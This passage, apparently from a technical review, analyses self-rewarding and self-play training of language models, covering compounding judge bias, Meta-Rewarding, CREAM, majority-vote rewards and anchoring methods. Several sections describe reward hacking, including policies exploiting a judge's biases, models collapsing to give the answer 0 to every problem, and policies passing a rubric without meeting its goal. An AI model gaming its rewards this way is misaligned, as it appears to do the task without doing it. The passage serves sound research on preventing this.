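
Random judging errors partly cancel because they push the model in different directions on different prompts, but a bias pushes it in the same direction every time. If the judge favours long answers, a confident tone or wording like its own, it will tend to choose responses with that feature, and DPO will make the feature more common. The newly trained model is then the next judge, and if training has also raised the scores it gives to such responses, the bias gets stronger.

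For example, imagine that 20% of a model's responses end with a summary, and that these summaries make no difference to quality. Between two otherwise equal responses, the judge prefers the one with a summary 60% of the time. If the next model reproduces the winners of pairwise comparisons, a share p of responses with summaries becomes

p · ( p + 2w(1 − p) )

where w is the rate at which the judge prefers summaries. The table compares a frozen judge with one whose preference grows by 10 points a round. All the starting numbers are invented.

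| Round | Preference of the changing judge | Summaries, changing judge | Summaries, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 60% | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| 3 | 80% | 43% | 31% |

The third round's judge would choose the final model's responses over the starting model's in 57% of comparisons, although they are no better. The bias spreads even when the judge is frozen, but more slowly.

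Training a model on its own responses does not necessarily strengthen its biases as a judge, so the growth in the second column is an assumption. But there is evidence that updating the judge can matter a lot. When Zhu and colleagues flipped some of the correct preference labels, quality fell much further if the model kept judging itself than if the judge was frozen.

### Training the judge as well as the policy

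Ordinary self-rewarding trains the model to write better responses and relies on that training to improve its judging too. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* trains both skills directly. One model writes responses as the actor, scores them as the judge, and decides which of two judgements is more accurate as the meta-judge.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on judging examples, then ran four rounds with 5,000 prompts each. The actor wrote seven responses to each prompt, and the judge scored each response 11 times on the five-point scale. Length control worked as in the self-rewarding baseline described earlier, with a parameter ρ setting how close to the top or bottom score a response must be to qualify as chosen or rejected. If scores run from 3.8 to 4.8 and ρ is 0.3, the chosen response is the shortest of those scoring at least 4.5, and the rejected one is the longest of those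 scoring at most 4.1.

To train the judge, the researchers chose, for each prompt, the response whose 11 scores varied most. The meta-judge compared the judgements of that response in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers gave less weight to wins in whichever position won more often, then converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The highest-rated and lowest-rated judgements formed a DPO pair. Because the meta-judge also favoured long judgements, they discarded pairs in which the chosen judgement was too long. They trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

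The table compares this method with self-rewarding that controls length but does not train the judge. Win rates are length-controlled and come from AlpacaEval 2. Agreement is measured against human rankings of answers from Open Assistant.

| Round | Win rate, self-rewarding | Win rate, meta-rewarding | Agreement, self-rewarding | Agreement, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.47% | 25.47% | 63.20% | 63.20% |
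| 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% | 63.04% | 57.73% |
| 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% | 64.14% | 66.64% |
| 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% | 60.23% | 63.35% |
| 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% | 61.48% | 62.96% |

Meta-rewarding's win rate rose in every round and ended slightly above the 38.77% that SPPO reached from the same base model with an outside judge. Most of its advantage over self-rewarding appeared in the fourth round, when the researchers set ρ to 0.4 for meta-rewarding and 0.1 for self-rewarding, so some of the difference may come from tuning. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, meta-rewarding finished at 29.1% and self-rewarding at 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points, so chance could explain the gap.

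The judge did not improve in the same way. With a tie counted as half an agreement, its agreement with people rose from 57.73% after the first round to 66.64% after the second, then slipped to about where it started. With ties left out, meta-rewarding's agreement was 64.59% at the start and 61.98%, 68.33%, 65.24% and 64.82% after the four rounds. Comparing the two sets of figures suggests that the judge tied about 35% of pairs after the first round and 9% after the second. Fewer ties therefore explain some of the rise in the second round, but agreement still rises and then falls when ties are left out.

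In the original self-rewarding experiment, agreement rose after both rounds, reaching 81.7%. Its result may differ from those in the table partly because it stopped after two rounds. Both loops in the table also improved between the first and second rounds, then got worse in the third. The end of judge training cannot fully explain the third-round decline, because the self-rewarding loop also declined and never trained its judge.

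The starting judges were also very different. Judging examples raised agreement by 13.6 points for the 70-billion-parameter model that Yuan and colleagues used, but by only 0.4 points here. A weaker judge may degrade more easily. The fall after the second round could also be due to chance, since it amounts to about 22 of the roughly 600 pairs in the test, which has 580 responses to 190 prompts.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* attributes the fall to a growing difference between the model's responses and the human-written answers in the test. A second test, on about 170 pairs of responses written by the starting model, gives this some support because the judge's agreement with GPT-4 did not fall in the same way. It was 55.05% after the second round and 57.44% after the fourth. Both figures are only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, so the judge was poor at telling apart two responses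 from the same model when the pairs were not chosen for a large difference in score.

The meta-judge developed strong biases after a single round of training. When two judgements gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When the scores were the same, it chose the judgement in the first position 48% of the time, then 88%. Training on these choices raised the average score the judge gave from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. This is direct evidence that a self-judge's biases can compound. A policy's win rate can keep rising while this happens, at least for four rounds with GPT-4 as the evaluator.

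Although the scores were high, the judge began to give fractional ones such as 4.75 and 4.9 where the instructions called for whole points. This made it easier to separate good responses from slightly better ones.

### Agreement between successive models

If a model ranks two responses one way in one round and the opposite way in the next, they are probably close in quality. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) use such reversals in *CREAM* to decide how far to trust the model's labels. Their implicit reward is like DICE's, but they always measure it against the initial model, as log π_t − log π_0. They found that prompted judging worked poorly in models with about seven billion parameters.

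The current model and its predecessor each rank five responses to every prompt. Kendall's tau measures how well the rankings match, by taking the share of pairs in the same order and subtracting the share in the opposite order. If one model ranks the responses A, B, C, D, E and the other ranks them A, C, B, D, E, they agree on nine of the ten pairs, so tau is 0.8. The consistency rate C is (tau + 1)/2, or 0.9 in this case. The training loss uses the average of C over all prompts:

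L = C · L_DPO(chosen, rejected) + (1 − C) · L_DPO(rejected, chosen)

The second term reverses the label. If C is 0.9, the loss is lowest when the model's implied probability of preferring the chosen response is 90%, whereas ordinary DPO keeps pushing that probability towards 100%. Because C is the same for the whole round, the method softens every label equally, however doubtful it is.

Wang and colleagues ran five rounds of preference training on Llama 3 and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks in science, social reasoning and mathematics.

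| Round | Ordinary self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.24% | 80.24% |
| 1 | 80.99% | 81.72% |
| 2 | 80.71% | 83.37% |
| 3 | 79.32% | 83.65% |
| 4 | 75.55% | 83.08% |
| 5 | 68.59% | 82.73% |

Ordinary self-rewarding lost almost 12 points, mostly in the last two rounds, so a study that stopped after two rounds would have missed the decline. Each round used about 9,600 prompts and the original pool had 21,000, so the later rounds probably reused some. The researchers did not run a five-round comparison with an outside judge, so some of the decline could come from repeated training rather than self-judging.

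CREAM's advantage does not seem to come only from smaller updates. After two rounds, the full method reached 83.37%, compared with 81.32% for ordinary DPO with its loss scaled down to a quarter and 81.29% for a version of CREAM with a hand-picked C.

In the first round, the average C was 0.39, so the two rankings were opposed more often than they agreed. This may be because the initial model has no earlier reference for an implicit reward, so the researchers ranked its responses by raw likelihood instead. When C is below 0.5, the reversed term has more weight. If the researchers used this average as their algorithm specifies, the first round pushed the model slightly towards the responses it had ranked lowest. Accuracy still rose by 1.5 points, which the model's own preferences can hardly explain.

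CREAM can limit the harm from unstable judgements but cannot detect a stable bias. By the second round, the model still ranked no more than 70% of test pairs correctly, even though C had risen to 0.92. A judge that always preferred the longer response would have a C of 1 and could often be wrong. In the earlier example, successive judges would agree that summaries are better, so CREAM would give more weight to the biased labels. Softer labels also change the model less, which by itself makes successive rankings more alike.

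With Llama 2, a weaker model, CREAM's consistency method raised average accuracy only slightly, from 49.35% to 50.51% in two rounds. Ordinary self-rewarding lowered it to 40.08%, while using an outside judge with access to the benchmarks' labels raised it to 59.35%.

### Agreement between two judges in one model

A model trained with DPO can judge a pair of responses either by giving a verdict when prompted or through its implicit reward. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that the two methods disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs over three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding with Mistral-7B, about as often as two coin tosses would. If the methods' errors were independent, a disagreement rate of 50% would mean that at least one of them was right only half the time.

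Their method trains the judges to agree. For each pair of responses, P is the implicit reward's distribution over which response is better, and Q is the prompted judge's. The consistency loss is

L_cons = 1[P is confident] · ( KL(Q ‖ P) + H(Q) ) + 1[Q is confident] · ( KL(P ‖ Q) + H(P) )

and the full loss is

L = 1[both prefer the same response] · L_DPO + α · L_cons

Each bracketed condition counts as 1 when it is true and 0 otherwise. A judge is confident when its probability for either response exceeds a threshold. In each KL term, the second distribution is a fixed target, so training moves the other judge's probabilities towards those of the confident judge. H is entropy, and minimising it keeps both judges from settling on a 50% probability for each response. DPO trains only on pairs where the judges agree.

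Suppose the threshold is 90%, the implicit reward gives response A a 95% chance of being better, and the prompted judge gives it a 40% chance. Training raises the prompted judge's figure. Once that figure passes 50%, the pair enters DPO with the more confident judge's preference, A, as the chosen response, whether or not A is better.

Agreement between judges is useful when they make different mistakes. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they are right on about 84% of the pairs where they agree. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the figure stays at 70%. For two judges that share all their weights, it is probably somewhere in between, and training them to agree may make their errors more alike.

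Zhou and colleagues also try to reduce shared biases by averaging the prompted judge over two wordings and both response orders, and by subtracting a length penalty from both judges' preferences. Over three rounds of 4,000 pairs each, they report a 14% improvement in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, more than ordinary self-rewarding achieved. They also report that the model became better at predicting preferences, which suggests that greater consistency came with some gain in accuracy in this case. Three rounds are too few to show whether the two judges would eventually converge on the same mistake.

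### Rewarding the most common answer

For problems with a definite answer, a model can be rewarded for giving the answer it gives most often. Prasad and colleagues used such majority votes to choose DPO pairs for two rounds. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used them as rewards in much longer runs of reinforcement learning. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. A solution received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one for that problem and 0 otherwise. Training on these rewards changed the model slightly, and its new solutions determined the next votes.

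At first, this worked about as well as training with correct answers. On three sets of competition problems that the model had not trained on, its peak accuracy was about twice that of the starting model. When the training problems came from MATH or past AIME competitions, the peak matched that of training with correct answers. With DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, the model reached about 75% of the final performance that correct answers produced.

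On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. At 16 problems per step, the model had seen at most 9,600 problems by then, so the collapse began before it had finished one pass through the data. On MATH, performance collapsed after more than two passes. As accuracy fell, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model suddenly rose. The collapsed model wrote nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Someone measuring entropy over all tokens could have concluded that its output was becoming more varied.

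*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a simpler version of this result. For a single prompt, training on majority votes drives the probability of the initially most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. If the most common answer was initially correct for 60% of problems, training on each problem separately would result in 60% accuracy. Accuracy can fall much lower in real training because all the problems share the same weights. A model that learns to answer every question with the same number earns the maximum reward without solving anything.

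Other experiments ended the same way. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B was trained on science problems and by step 846 was answering 0 to every question. In one case, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but still gave 0 as its final answer. Every sampled response gave 0, so the wrong answer received a reward of 1. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also found that models trained on majority votes answered 0 after correct reasoning. All three self-rewarding methods it used as baselines collapsed on both MATH and a set of about 14,000 DAPO problems.

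The model may still have been able to reason, since correct answers still appeared in its working. The reward depended only on the final answer, and training changed that part of the response. A prompted judge that evaluates the whole solution should be less likely to reward a constant answer, but the policy could learn to exploit the judge's biases instead.

Collapse is less likely when the model trains repeatedly on a few problems. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without labels and saw no fall in accuracy. The model settled on one answer to each problem. Once all 32 of its solutions to a problem agreed, they earned the same reward, so the training signal disappeared. The researchers suggest that with a large dataset, a constant supply of new problems keeps pushing the model towards agreement until it finds a single answer it can give to every problem.

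The researchers also prevented the collapse by using the starting model's majority votes as fixed labels throughout training. Accuracy was similar to when the labels were updated, so updating them had added instability with little benefit. Training only on the easiest third of DAPO delayed the collapse and let the model keep improving over three passes. The researchers could identify the easiest problems without knowing the correct answers, by selecting those with the largest majorities.

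Exploration may also help. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* reports that it can keep more correct answers among a model's samples during this kind of training, but does not show how to correct a wrong majority or repair a model that has already collapsed.

### When the model also writes the problems

In all these experiments, the prompts came from people, a dataset or a separate model. Some newer systems let the model write its own. R-Zero, for example, uses two models called the Challenger and the Solver, and repeats these steps:

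1. The Challenger learns to write questions that leave the Solver uncertain, while the Solver's weights stay fixed.
2. The system filters the questions and uses the Solver's most common answer to each as its label.
3. The Solver trains on these questions and labels.

Rewarding the Challenger for questions that leave the Solver uncertain should keep the questions from becoming too easy as the Solver improves. But a question can leave the Solver uncertain because it is hard, or because it is ambiguous or has no answer. Majority votes are also least reliable when the Solver's answers are divided, so the Challenger gets higher rewards for questions whose labels are more likely to be wrong.

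Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, report that R-Zero's early gains fade as self-play continues. They blame a "diversity illusion", in which the questions look varied but repeat a few underlying patterns. One cause is that the system encourages variety only within each batch, so the Challenger can return to old patterns in later rounds. Another is that different wording can conceal the same problem. For instance, a question about two pipes filling a tank may need the same calculation as one about two painters sharing a job.

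*OCNR* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, gives a similar explanation for what it calls iteration-collapse, in which performance rises over the first rounds and then falls. The problem writer drifts towards a narrow set of problems that the solver has already learned. Further training then helps the solver little and becomes unstable.

The proposed remedy is a novelty reward that researchers can add to existing self-play systems. It works as follows:

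1. The system keeps a record of problems it has already used for training.
2. A "Seen Detector" learns to recognise problems like these from the solver's internal representations. It is a one-class detector, meaning that it learns only from examples of seen problems and needs no examples of new ones.
3. When the problem writer proposes something too close to an earlier problem, it receives a penalty.

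Comparing internal representations may show when two differently worded problems need the same solution method. Keeping a record across rounds also stops the writer from returning to old problems. *OCNR* reports that, in tests on mathematics and code, the method reduced iteration-collapse, consistently improved results and let models keep improving for many more rounds.

If a novelty reward sustains improvement, that supports the claim that repetition was part of the problem. It does not show that the new questions had correct labels, because a badly formed question can be highly novel. The rest of the system must therefore still reject questions that have no answer or whose majority answer is wrong.

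Researchers disagree about the main cause of these failures. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites one explanation that the problem writer learns to exploit its reward. It also cites a finding that the rule for admitting tasks into training affects stability more than the reward design does.

*Survive or Collapse* (2026) makes the same argument about admission rules. In its experiments, a strict filter on tasks the model wrote for itself prevented collapse under every reward tested, and no reward prevented collapse without the filter. This result need not contradict those for the novelty reward, which its developers add to self-play systems that may already filter their tasks. But it suggests that rewarding novelty would be a poor substitute for checking the tasks.

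Rising rewards are not reliable evidence that the problems are still useful. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) tracked nine rounds of self-play on three kinds of reasoning task. It measured epiplexity, an estimate of how much structure a model with limited computing power can learn from data. Rewards gradually rose while epiplexity fluctuated. Between the first two rounds of one task, the solver's average reward rose from 0.147 to 0.569, but epiplexity rose by only about 1%.

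A model that writes its own problems can also be more sensitive to errors in checking. In theory, when the set of tasks is fixed, noisy checking harms training only if the checker is worse than chance. *Survive or Collapse* found that self-play collapsed while the checker was still better than chance. Performance on tasks like those in training collapsed at a noise level of 0.40, and average performance over all tasks collapsed at 0.70. Faulty tasks that pass the check influence which tasks the model proposes next, so the errors build up. Problems appeared in the training measures before validation scores collapsed, which could give developers some warning.

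## Whether outside input prevents collapse

Closed loops drift because each round starts from the previous round's result. An anchor is anything the loop does not change, such as a fixed reference model, a store of reference data, a separate judge or a set of correct answers. A fixed reference model can keep answers varied without making them more accurate. Correct answers can keep a model accurate, but its responses may still become more alike.

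### Fixed and moving reference models

Most preference training already includes a KL penalty, which anchors the model to a reference model. The penalty's effect over several rounds depends on whether that reference changes. In the earlier example, three responses start at 50%, 30% and 20% and have fixed rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. With a KL weight of 1, the first round's optimum is 32.5%, 32.2% and 35.3%. If the starting model remains the reference, every later round has the same optimum, so the distribution stays there.

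If each new model becomes the next reference, the shift compounds. The table measures KL divergence in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give.

| Round | Probabilities with a moving reference | KL from the previous round | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5 / 32.2 / 35.3 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 17.9 / 29.2 / 52.9 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 8.5 / 22.9 / 68.5 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1.5 / 10.8 / 87.7 | 0.02 | 1.13 |

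The penalty applies to the values in the third column, which stay small and even shrink. A developer who monitored only those values would conclude that training was stabilizing, even though the model was moving steadily away from its starting point.

The model improves less with the fixed reference. Its average reward rises from 0.35 to 0.51, compared with 0.93 after five rounds with a moving reference. A weaker penalty would allow more improvement but also more narrowing. If rewards range from 0 to 1, a fixed reference with a KL weight of 1 lets the odds between two responses change by a factor of at most 2.7, however many rounds follow. With a weight of 0.1, the limit is about 22,000, so the fixed reference hardly restrains the model.

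Self-judging weakens the anchor further because the reward can change between rounds. Suppose the reward is the current model's own log-probability and the starting model π₀ stays as the reference. The exact update is then

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π₀(y) · π_t(y)^{1/τ}

where τ is the KL weight. Each round's distribution is the starting one raised to some power and rescaled. With τ = 2, that power rises from 1 to 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2, which leaves the three responses at 66%, 24% and 11%. With τ = 1, it grows by one every round without limit, and with a smaller τ it grows exponentially. A fixed reference therefore stops this kind of loop from collapsing only if the penalty is strong enough to outweigh the model's growing confidence.

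### A penalty added to self-play

Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, tested the difference in self-play. They started from SPPO, whose loss compares each new policy only with the previous round's, and added a penalty for distance from the original model:

L_RSPO = L_SPPO + c · D(π, π_ref)

Here c sets the penalty's strength and D is a measure of distance. Tang and colleagues compared several choices of D. Reverse KL, the usual choice, penalises a policy for writing responses that the reference model would rarely write. Forward KL penalises it for dropping responses that the reference model would write. The χ² divergence penalises large increases in a response's probability more heavily than reverse KL.

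The main experiment followed SPPO's setup, with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the starting model and PairRM as the judge. To measure diversity, the researchers calculated self-BLEU, which measures how much responses share the same word sequences, on the first 200 tokens of 16 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt. A lower score means more varied wording. Using only the first 200 tokens reduces the effect of response length.

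| Penalty | Length-controlled win rate, rounds 1 to 3 | Self-BLEU, rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 24.79 / 26.89 / 28.53 | 0.751 / 0.754 / 0.758 |
| Reverse KL | 25.52 / 32.26 / 34.21 | 0.747 / 0.730 / 0.691 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 23.16 / 27.91 / 35.44 | 0.747 / 0.743 / 0.714 |
| χ² | 26.70 / 28.78 / 29.97 | 0.745 / 0.740 / 0.739 |

Without the penalty, responses became slightly more alike each round. With the reverse KL penalty, they became more varied, and the model also won more often. Quality and variety probably improved together in this case because the judge was weak. Tang and colleagues suggest that the reference model limits how far the policy can exploit PairRM's mistakes.

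The rise in variety is harder to explain, since a penalty for moving away from the starting model should at most restore that model's variety. Tang and colleagues argue that the original model has several distinct ways of answering and that the penalty leads the policy to recover them. The comparison omits the starting model's self-BLEU score, so we can't tell whether the penalised policy ended up more varied than the original or merely lost less variety. Self-BLEU also measures variety in wording rather than meaning, and Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training can move the two in opposite directions for stories.

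When Tang and colleagues extended SPPO to nine rounds, the best model came from the third, with a win rate of 29.17%, so more rounds without the anchor did not close the gap. But they tuned the strength of each penalty and ran SPPO with its default settings, which may favour RSPO. RSPO's advantage was also smaller for other models: 43.66% against 38.77% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 51.83% against 50.54% for Gemma-2-2B.

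### Mixing in reference data

Another option is to put some of the original distribution back into the training data every round. Ferbach and colleagues analyse a loop in which each model trains on a mixture of reference data and selected outputs:

p_{t+1}(y) = 1/(1+λ) · p_ref(y) + λ/(1+λ) · p_t(y) · H_t(y)

H_t(y) is the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of response y, and λ is the ratio of selected outputs to reference data. The mixture is half reference data when λ = 1 and two-thirds reference data when λ = 1/2.

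They prove two results for a loop that starts at the reference distribution. First, the expected value of e^r stays above its starting value in every later round, by at least

λ/(1+λ)³ · (K − 1)/K · Var_ref(e^r) / e^{r*}

where K is the number of outputs the judge chooses from, r* is the highest reward available and Var_ref is the variance under the reference distribution. Second, if λ is less than 1/(K − 1), the total drift has a limit that does not depend on the number of rounds:

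KL(p_t ‖ p_ref) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1))

In the three-response example with K = 2 and λ = 1/2, the probabilities of the responses settle at about 46%, 31% and 23%. Without reference data, the same selection moves them to 13%, 30% and 57% after five rounds, and they continue to shift. The theorem's bounds are loose. It allows a drift of 0.69 nats, but the actual drift is about 0.005. It guarantees a gain of 0.012 in the expected value of e^r, and the actual gain is 0.06.

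The condition on λ means that reference data must make up more than (K − 1)/K of the mixture, where K is the number of outputs the judge picks from. That is over half for two outputs and over three-quarters for four. A loop that samples seven responses per prompt, as *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* did, would need more than six-sevenths, so few developers would find this guarantee practical.

A simpler guarantee follows from the mixture formula and holds for any K and any reward. The reference data give each response a probability of at least p_ref(y)/(1+λ), so if half the data are reference data, no response can fall below half its starting probability. Even a small share of reference data prevents complete collapse, although one response may still take most of the probability. With a large K and a tenth of the mixture from the reference distribution, the three responses settle at 8%, 7%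 and 85%.

The same floor applies to errors. If 20% of the starting model's responses are wrong and half of each round's data come from that model, at least 10% of later responses will be wrong, even with a perfect judge. Human-written reference data with fewer errors would lower this minimum.

Ferbach and colleagues' theorems allow the reference data to be either real data or samples from the initial model, and the mathematics is the same. The initial model's samples therefore protect against narrowing as well as equally varied human text does, but they add no information that the model lacked at the start. Temporal Self-Rewarding and T-SPIN also use the initial model's responses, but as examples to move away from, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

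The image experiment that rewarded a classifier's confidence agrees with the theory. With λ = 1/2, the ten classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off. For preference pairs, the closest evidence is that DICE succeeded with a half-and-half mixture, but that test measured win rates, not diversity.

### Selecting by more than one standard

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, ask what happens when two standards take turns in selecting a model's outputs. Each time the loop selects an output, it uses reward r₁ with probability q and reward r₂ otherwise. With many candidates per selection, the update is

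p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y) · [ q · e^{r₁(y)} / E[e^{r₁}] + (1 − q) · e^{r₂(y)} / E[e^{r₂}] ]

Each of the two rewards has its own denominator, which grows as that reward's highest-scoring output becomes more common. If r₁'s highest-scoring output has probability a and r₁ scores everything else far lower, that probability is multiplied by about q/a, so it rises when a is below q and falls when a is above q. Averaging the two rewards would instead produce a single reward with a single highest-scoring output.

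For example, suppose one group of judges gives response A a reward of 4 and response C a reward of 0, and an equally influential group does the reverse. If the model starts out producing A 90% of the time and C 10%, the split becomes 57% to 43% after one round and about even after two. A single standard that favoured A would have eliminated C.

The proof depends on three main conditions:

- Each reward has its own region of near-best responses, the two regions do not overlap, and the starting model gives both some probability.
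- Every response outside those regions loses probability in every round.
- Each reward scores the other's region well below its own, so selecting by one does not also promote the other's favourites.

Under these conditions, all the probability ends up in the two regions. The share in the first approaches q as the rewards become more sharply opposed.

When groups disagree less strongly, a minority's favourite response can disappear altogether. In the two-response example, a response survives only if its supporters make more than 1/(1 + e^Δ) of the selections, where Δ is the reward gap between the two responses. This threshold is 1.8% for a gap of 4 but 27% for a gap of 1, so with the smaller gap, a group that made a fifth of the selections would eventually lose its preferred response.

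Falahati and colleagues describe the final mixture as a fair compromise because it satisfies a weighted Nash bargaining solution. This is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get if talks failed, with the more influential side given more weight. Here, failure for each side means that the other side's favourites take all the probability. If a is the share of the first side's favourites, its gain is proportional to a and the other side's gain to 1 − a. With weights q and 1 − q, the product is proportional to a^q · (1 − a)^{1−q}, which is highest at a = q.

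That result compares only mixtures of the two favourites and omits responses that both groups find acceptable. Both groups would be better off with a response B that each rates at 3 than with the half-and-half mixture of A and C, which gives each an average reward of 2. The loop still eliminates B, because selection favours each group's top-rated response. If both groups rate B above about 3.3, B instead takes all the probability. The second condition in the proof rules out this case. Using several standards can therefore prevent collapse, but it can also eliminate a good compromise or lead to collapse onto a compromise.

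The theorem does not guarantee that probability stays spread out within each region. If every response in a region has the same reward, the responses keep their starting proportions. Otherwise, the probability can keep concentrating on fewer responses, and a model that ends with exactly two responses would still satisfy the theorem.

### Experiments with several rewards

Falahati and colleagues repeated Ferbach and colleagues' image experiment for 25 rounds, using rewards that each favoured one class of object. The table shows how evenly the images were spread across classes, measured as entropy in nats. Ten equally common classes would have an entropy of 2.30.

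| Rewards | Class entropy |
|---|---|
| One | 0.03 |
| Two, used equally | 1.10 |
| Three, used equally | 1.36 |
| Four, used equally | 1.67 |
| Five, used equally | 1.69 |
| Two, used 40% and 60% of the time | 0.79 |
| Two, used 30% and 70% of the time | 0.04 |

With five rewards, the spread is about what five or six equally common classes would give. Image quality also improved as the number of rewards grew. But the bottom row counts against the claim that the final mixture reflects each group's influence. If the two rewards were well separated, one used for 30% of the selections should have kept about 30% of the probability, yet the images were almost as concentrated as with a single reward.

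Another run used three reward models trained to score images on people's preferences or aesthetic appeal. Combining all three gave the best quality and diversity, but combining rewards did almost nothing to preserve variance in a reward that was left out. When selection ignored the aesthetic score, for instance, the variance of that score collapsed about as far as it did under a single reward. Using several rewards therefore preserves the differences those rewards measure, and a developer still has to decide which differences to preserve.

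The language-model test ran for 30 rounds, making it one of the longest loops in the literature. In each round, Qwen-2.5-1.5B wrote 500 responses and was then trained to copy the selected ones. One reward model scored helpfulness and another scored safety. Selecting by either alone improved that quality and harmed the other, while alternating between them kept both at competitive levels. The share of two-word sequences that were distinct was about 0.60 with alternating rewards and between 0.47 and 0.49 with a single reward. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, also rose less with alternating rewards.

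The two reward models were separate from the policy and stayed fixed, so the experiment does not show that a model judging its own outputs could provide the same protection by switching between instructions. A model told to judge first for helpfulness and then for safety might still prefer the same style both times. How the judgements are used in training also matters. Constitutional AI similarly chooses principles at random, but it then trains a single preference model on all the verdicts, which combines the standards into one score.

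### Several models instead of one

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, trained 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model on a collection of Wikipedia text divided among them. After each round, they pooled the models' outputs, shuffled them and divided them equally for the next round of training. The total amount of data stayed the same, so each of the 16 models received one-sixteenth of it.

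The single model did best at first because it had the most data to learn from. Its advantage lasted three rounds with OPT models and two with GPT-2 models. Over ten rounds, groups of four had the lowest average perplexity on real text. Groups of 16 started badly but improved as the rounds went on. Stopping after two rounds would have made the single model look best, which is a reason for caution about preference experiments of that length.

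Hodel and West also replaced 10% of the generated text with original text in each round. This helped the single model most but hardly changed the best number of models. With a larger version of OPT (350 million parameters), the best number over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16.

The proposed explanation for the benefit of using several models is that a model can still learn from text that is familiar to the model that wrote it. Splitting the data also gives each model fewer generated examples per round, which could slow the damage, but additional tests suggested that this does not fully account for the result. The drawbacks are weaker performance in the early rounds and the need to maintain several models.

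This experiment supports using several models to write responses, but it provides little evidence about using several to judge them, because no judge selected the text. If all the models learned from one judge, their preferences could still converge.

### Outside judgement

Training a model on its own output without selection gives a baseline for measuring what a judge adds. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, far larger than those in most model-collapse experiments. Each round, the model generated a billion tokens of text and continued its pretraining on them. Some runs began with an empty prompt and others with 3 or 64 tokens of real text.

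After three rounds, average scores on six benchmarks had fallen slightly with every version of the loop, from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 for the 7B model and from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6 for the 13B model. Training on a similar amount of real text raised the 7B model's average to 60.6 in one control run and left the 13B model's unchanged.

In a variation close to self-judging, the researchers had the 7B model generate three times as much text, sorted it by the model's own perplexity, and trained the model on the third it rated most likely. The score after one round was 59.8, compared with 59.5 without sorting and 59.9 before training. Selecting text by the model's confidence was therefore not enough for training on its own output to improve the model here, although confidence often identified correct answers in Huang and colleagues' reasoning tests.

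Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on pipelines designed by people, which "inject external intelligence" into the loop. They showed that naive copying fails, but they did not add human-designed prompts or filters one at a time to see which would make it succeed. They also found no consistent relationship between the diversity of generated text and benchmark scores, so loss of diversity may not have caused the decline.

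The most obvious way to add information is to use a separate judge instead of having the policy judge itself. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies language models that write out their judgements, reports that larger judges produced better policies, even among judges already larger than the policy. A self-judge cannot gain from this because it is always the same size as the policy. The study measured quality with another learned model, so the result may partly reflect what large models have in common.

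In the same experiments, a judge's accuracy on data like its own training data did not by itself predict how well a policy would learn from that judge, and partly trained judges sometimes worked better than fully trained ones. A developer therefore cannot choose a judge simply by how often it agrees with labels.

Written rubrics are a cheaper form of outside judgement. They list what a good response to a prompt should contain, which leaves less room for the judge's own taste. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the policy still learns to pass the rubric rather than meet the goal behind it, and that the rubric can become easier to exploit as the policy adapts. It attributes this either to a judge wrongly deciding that a response meets a criterion or to criteria that leave out something important. A better judge fixes only the first problem. Suppose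 a rubric for medical advice asks for three warning signs but doesn't mention false reassurance. A judge that applied the rubric perfectly would still give full marks to a response that listed the signs and then told the patient not to worry.

Checkable answers are harder to exploit, but they do little to preserve variety, as the experiments of Wu, Li and Liu showed. A developer who wants varied solutions must favour them in some other way, such as by choosing diverse training pairs, as Qin and colleagues did.

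### Self-judging in large training systems

Developers of large models have started to combine self-judging with checkable tasks. One example is Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025. Its announcement gives mathematics and competition programming as typical tasks with verifiable rewards, and writing research reports as a task that usually lacks them. For tasks without verifiable rewards, the model judges its own work during training.

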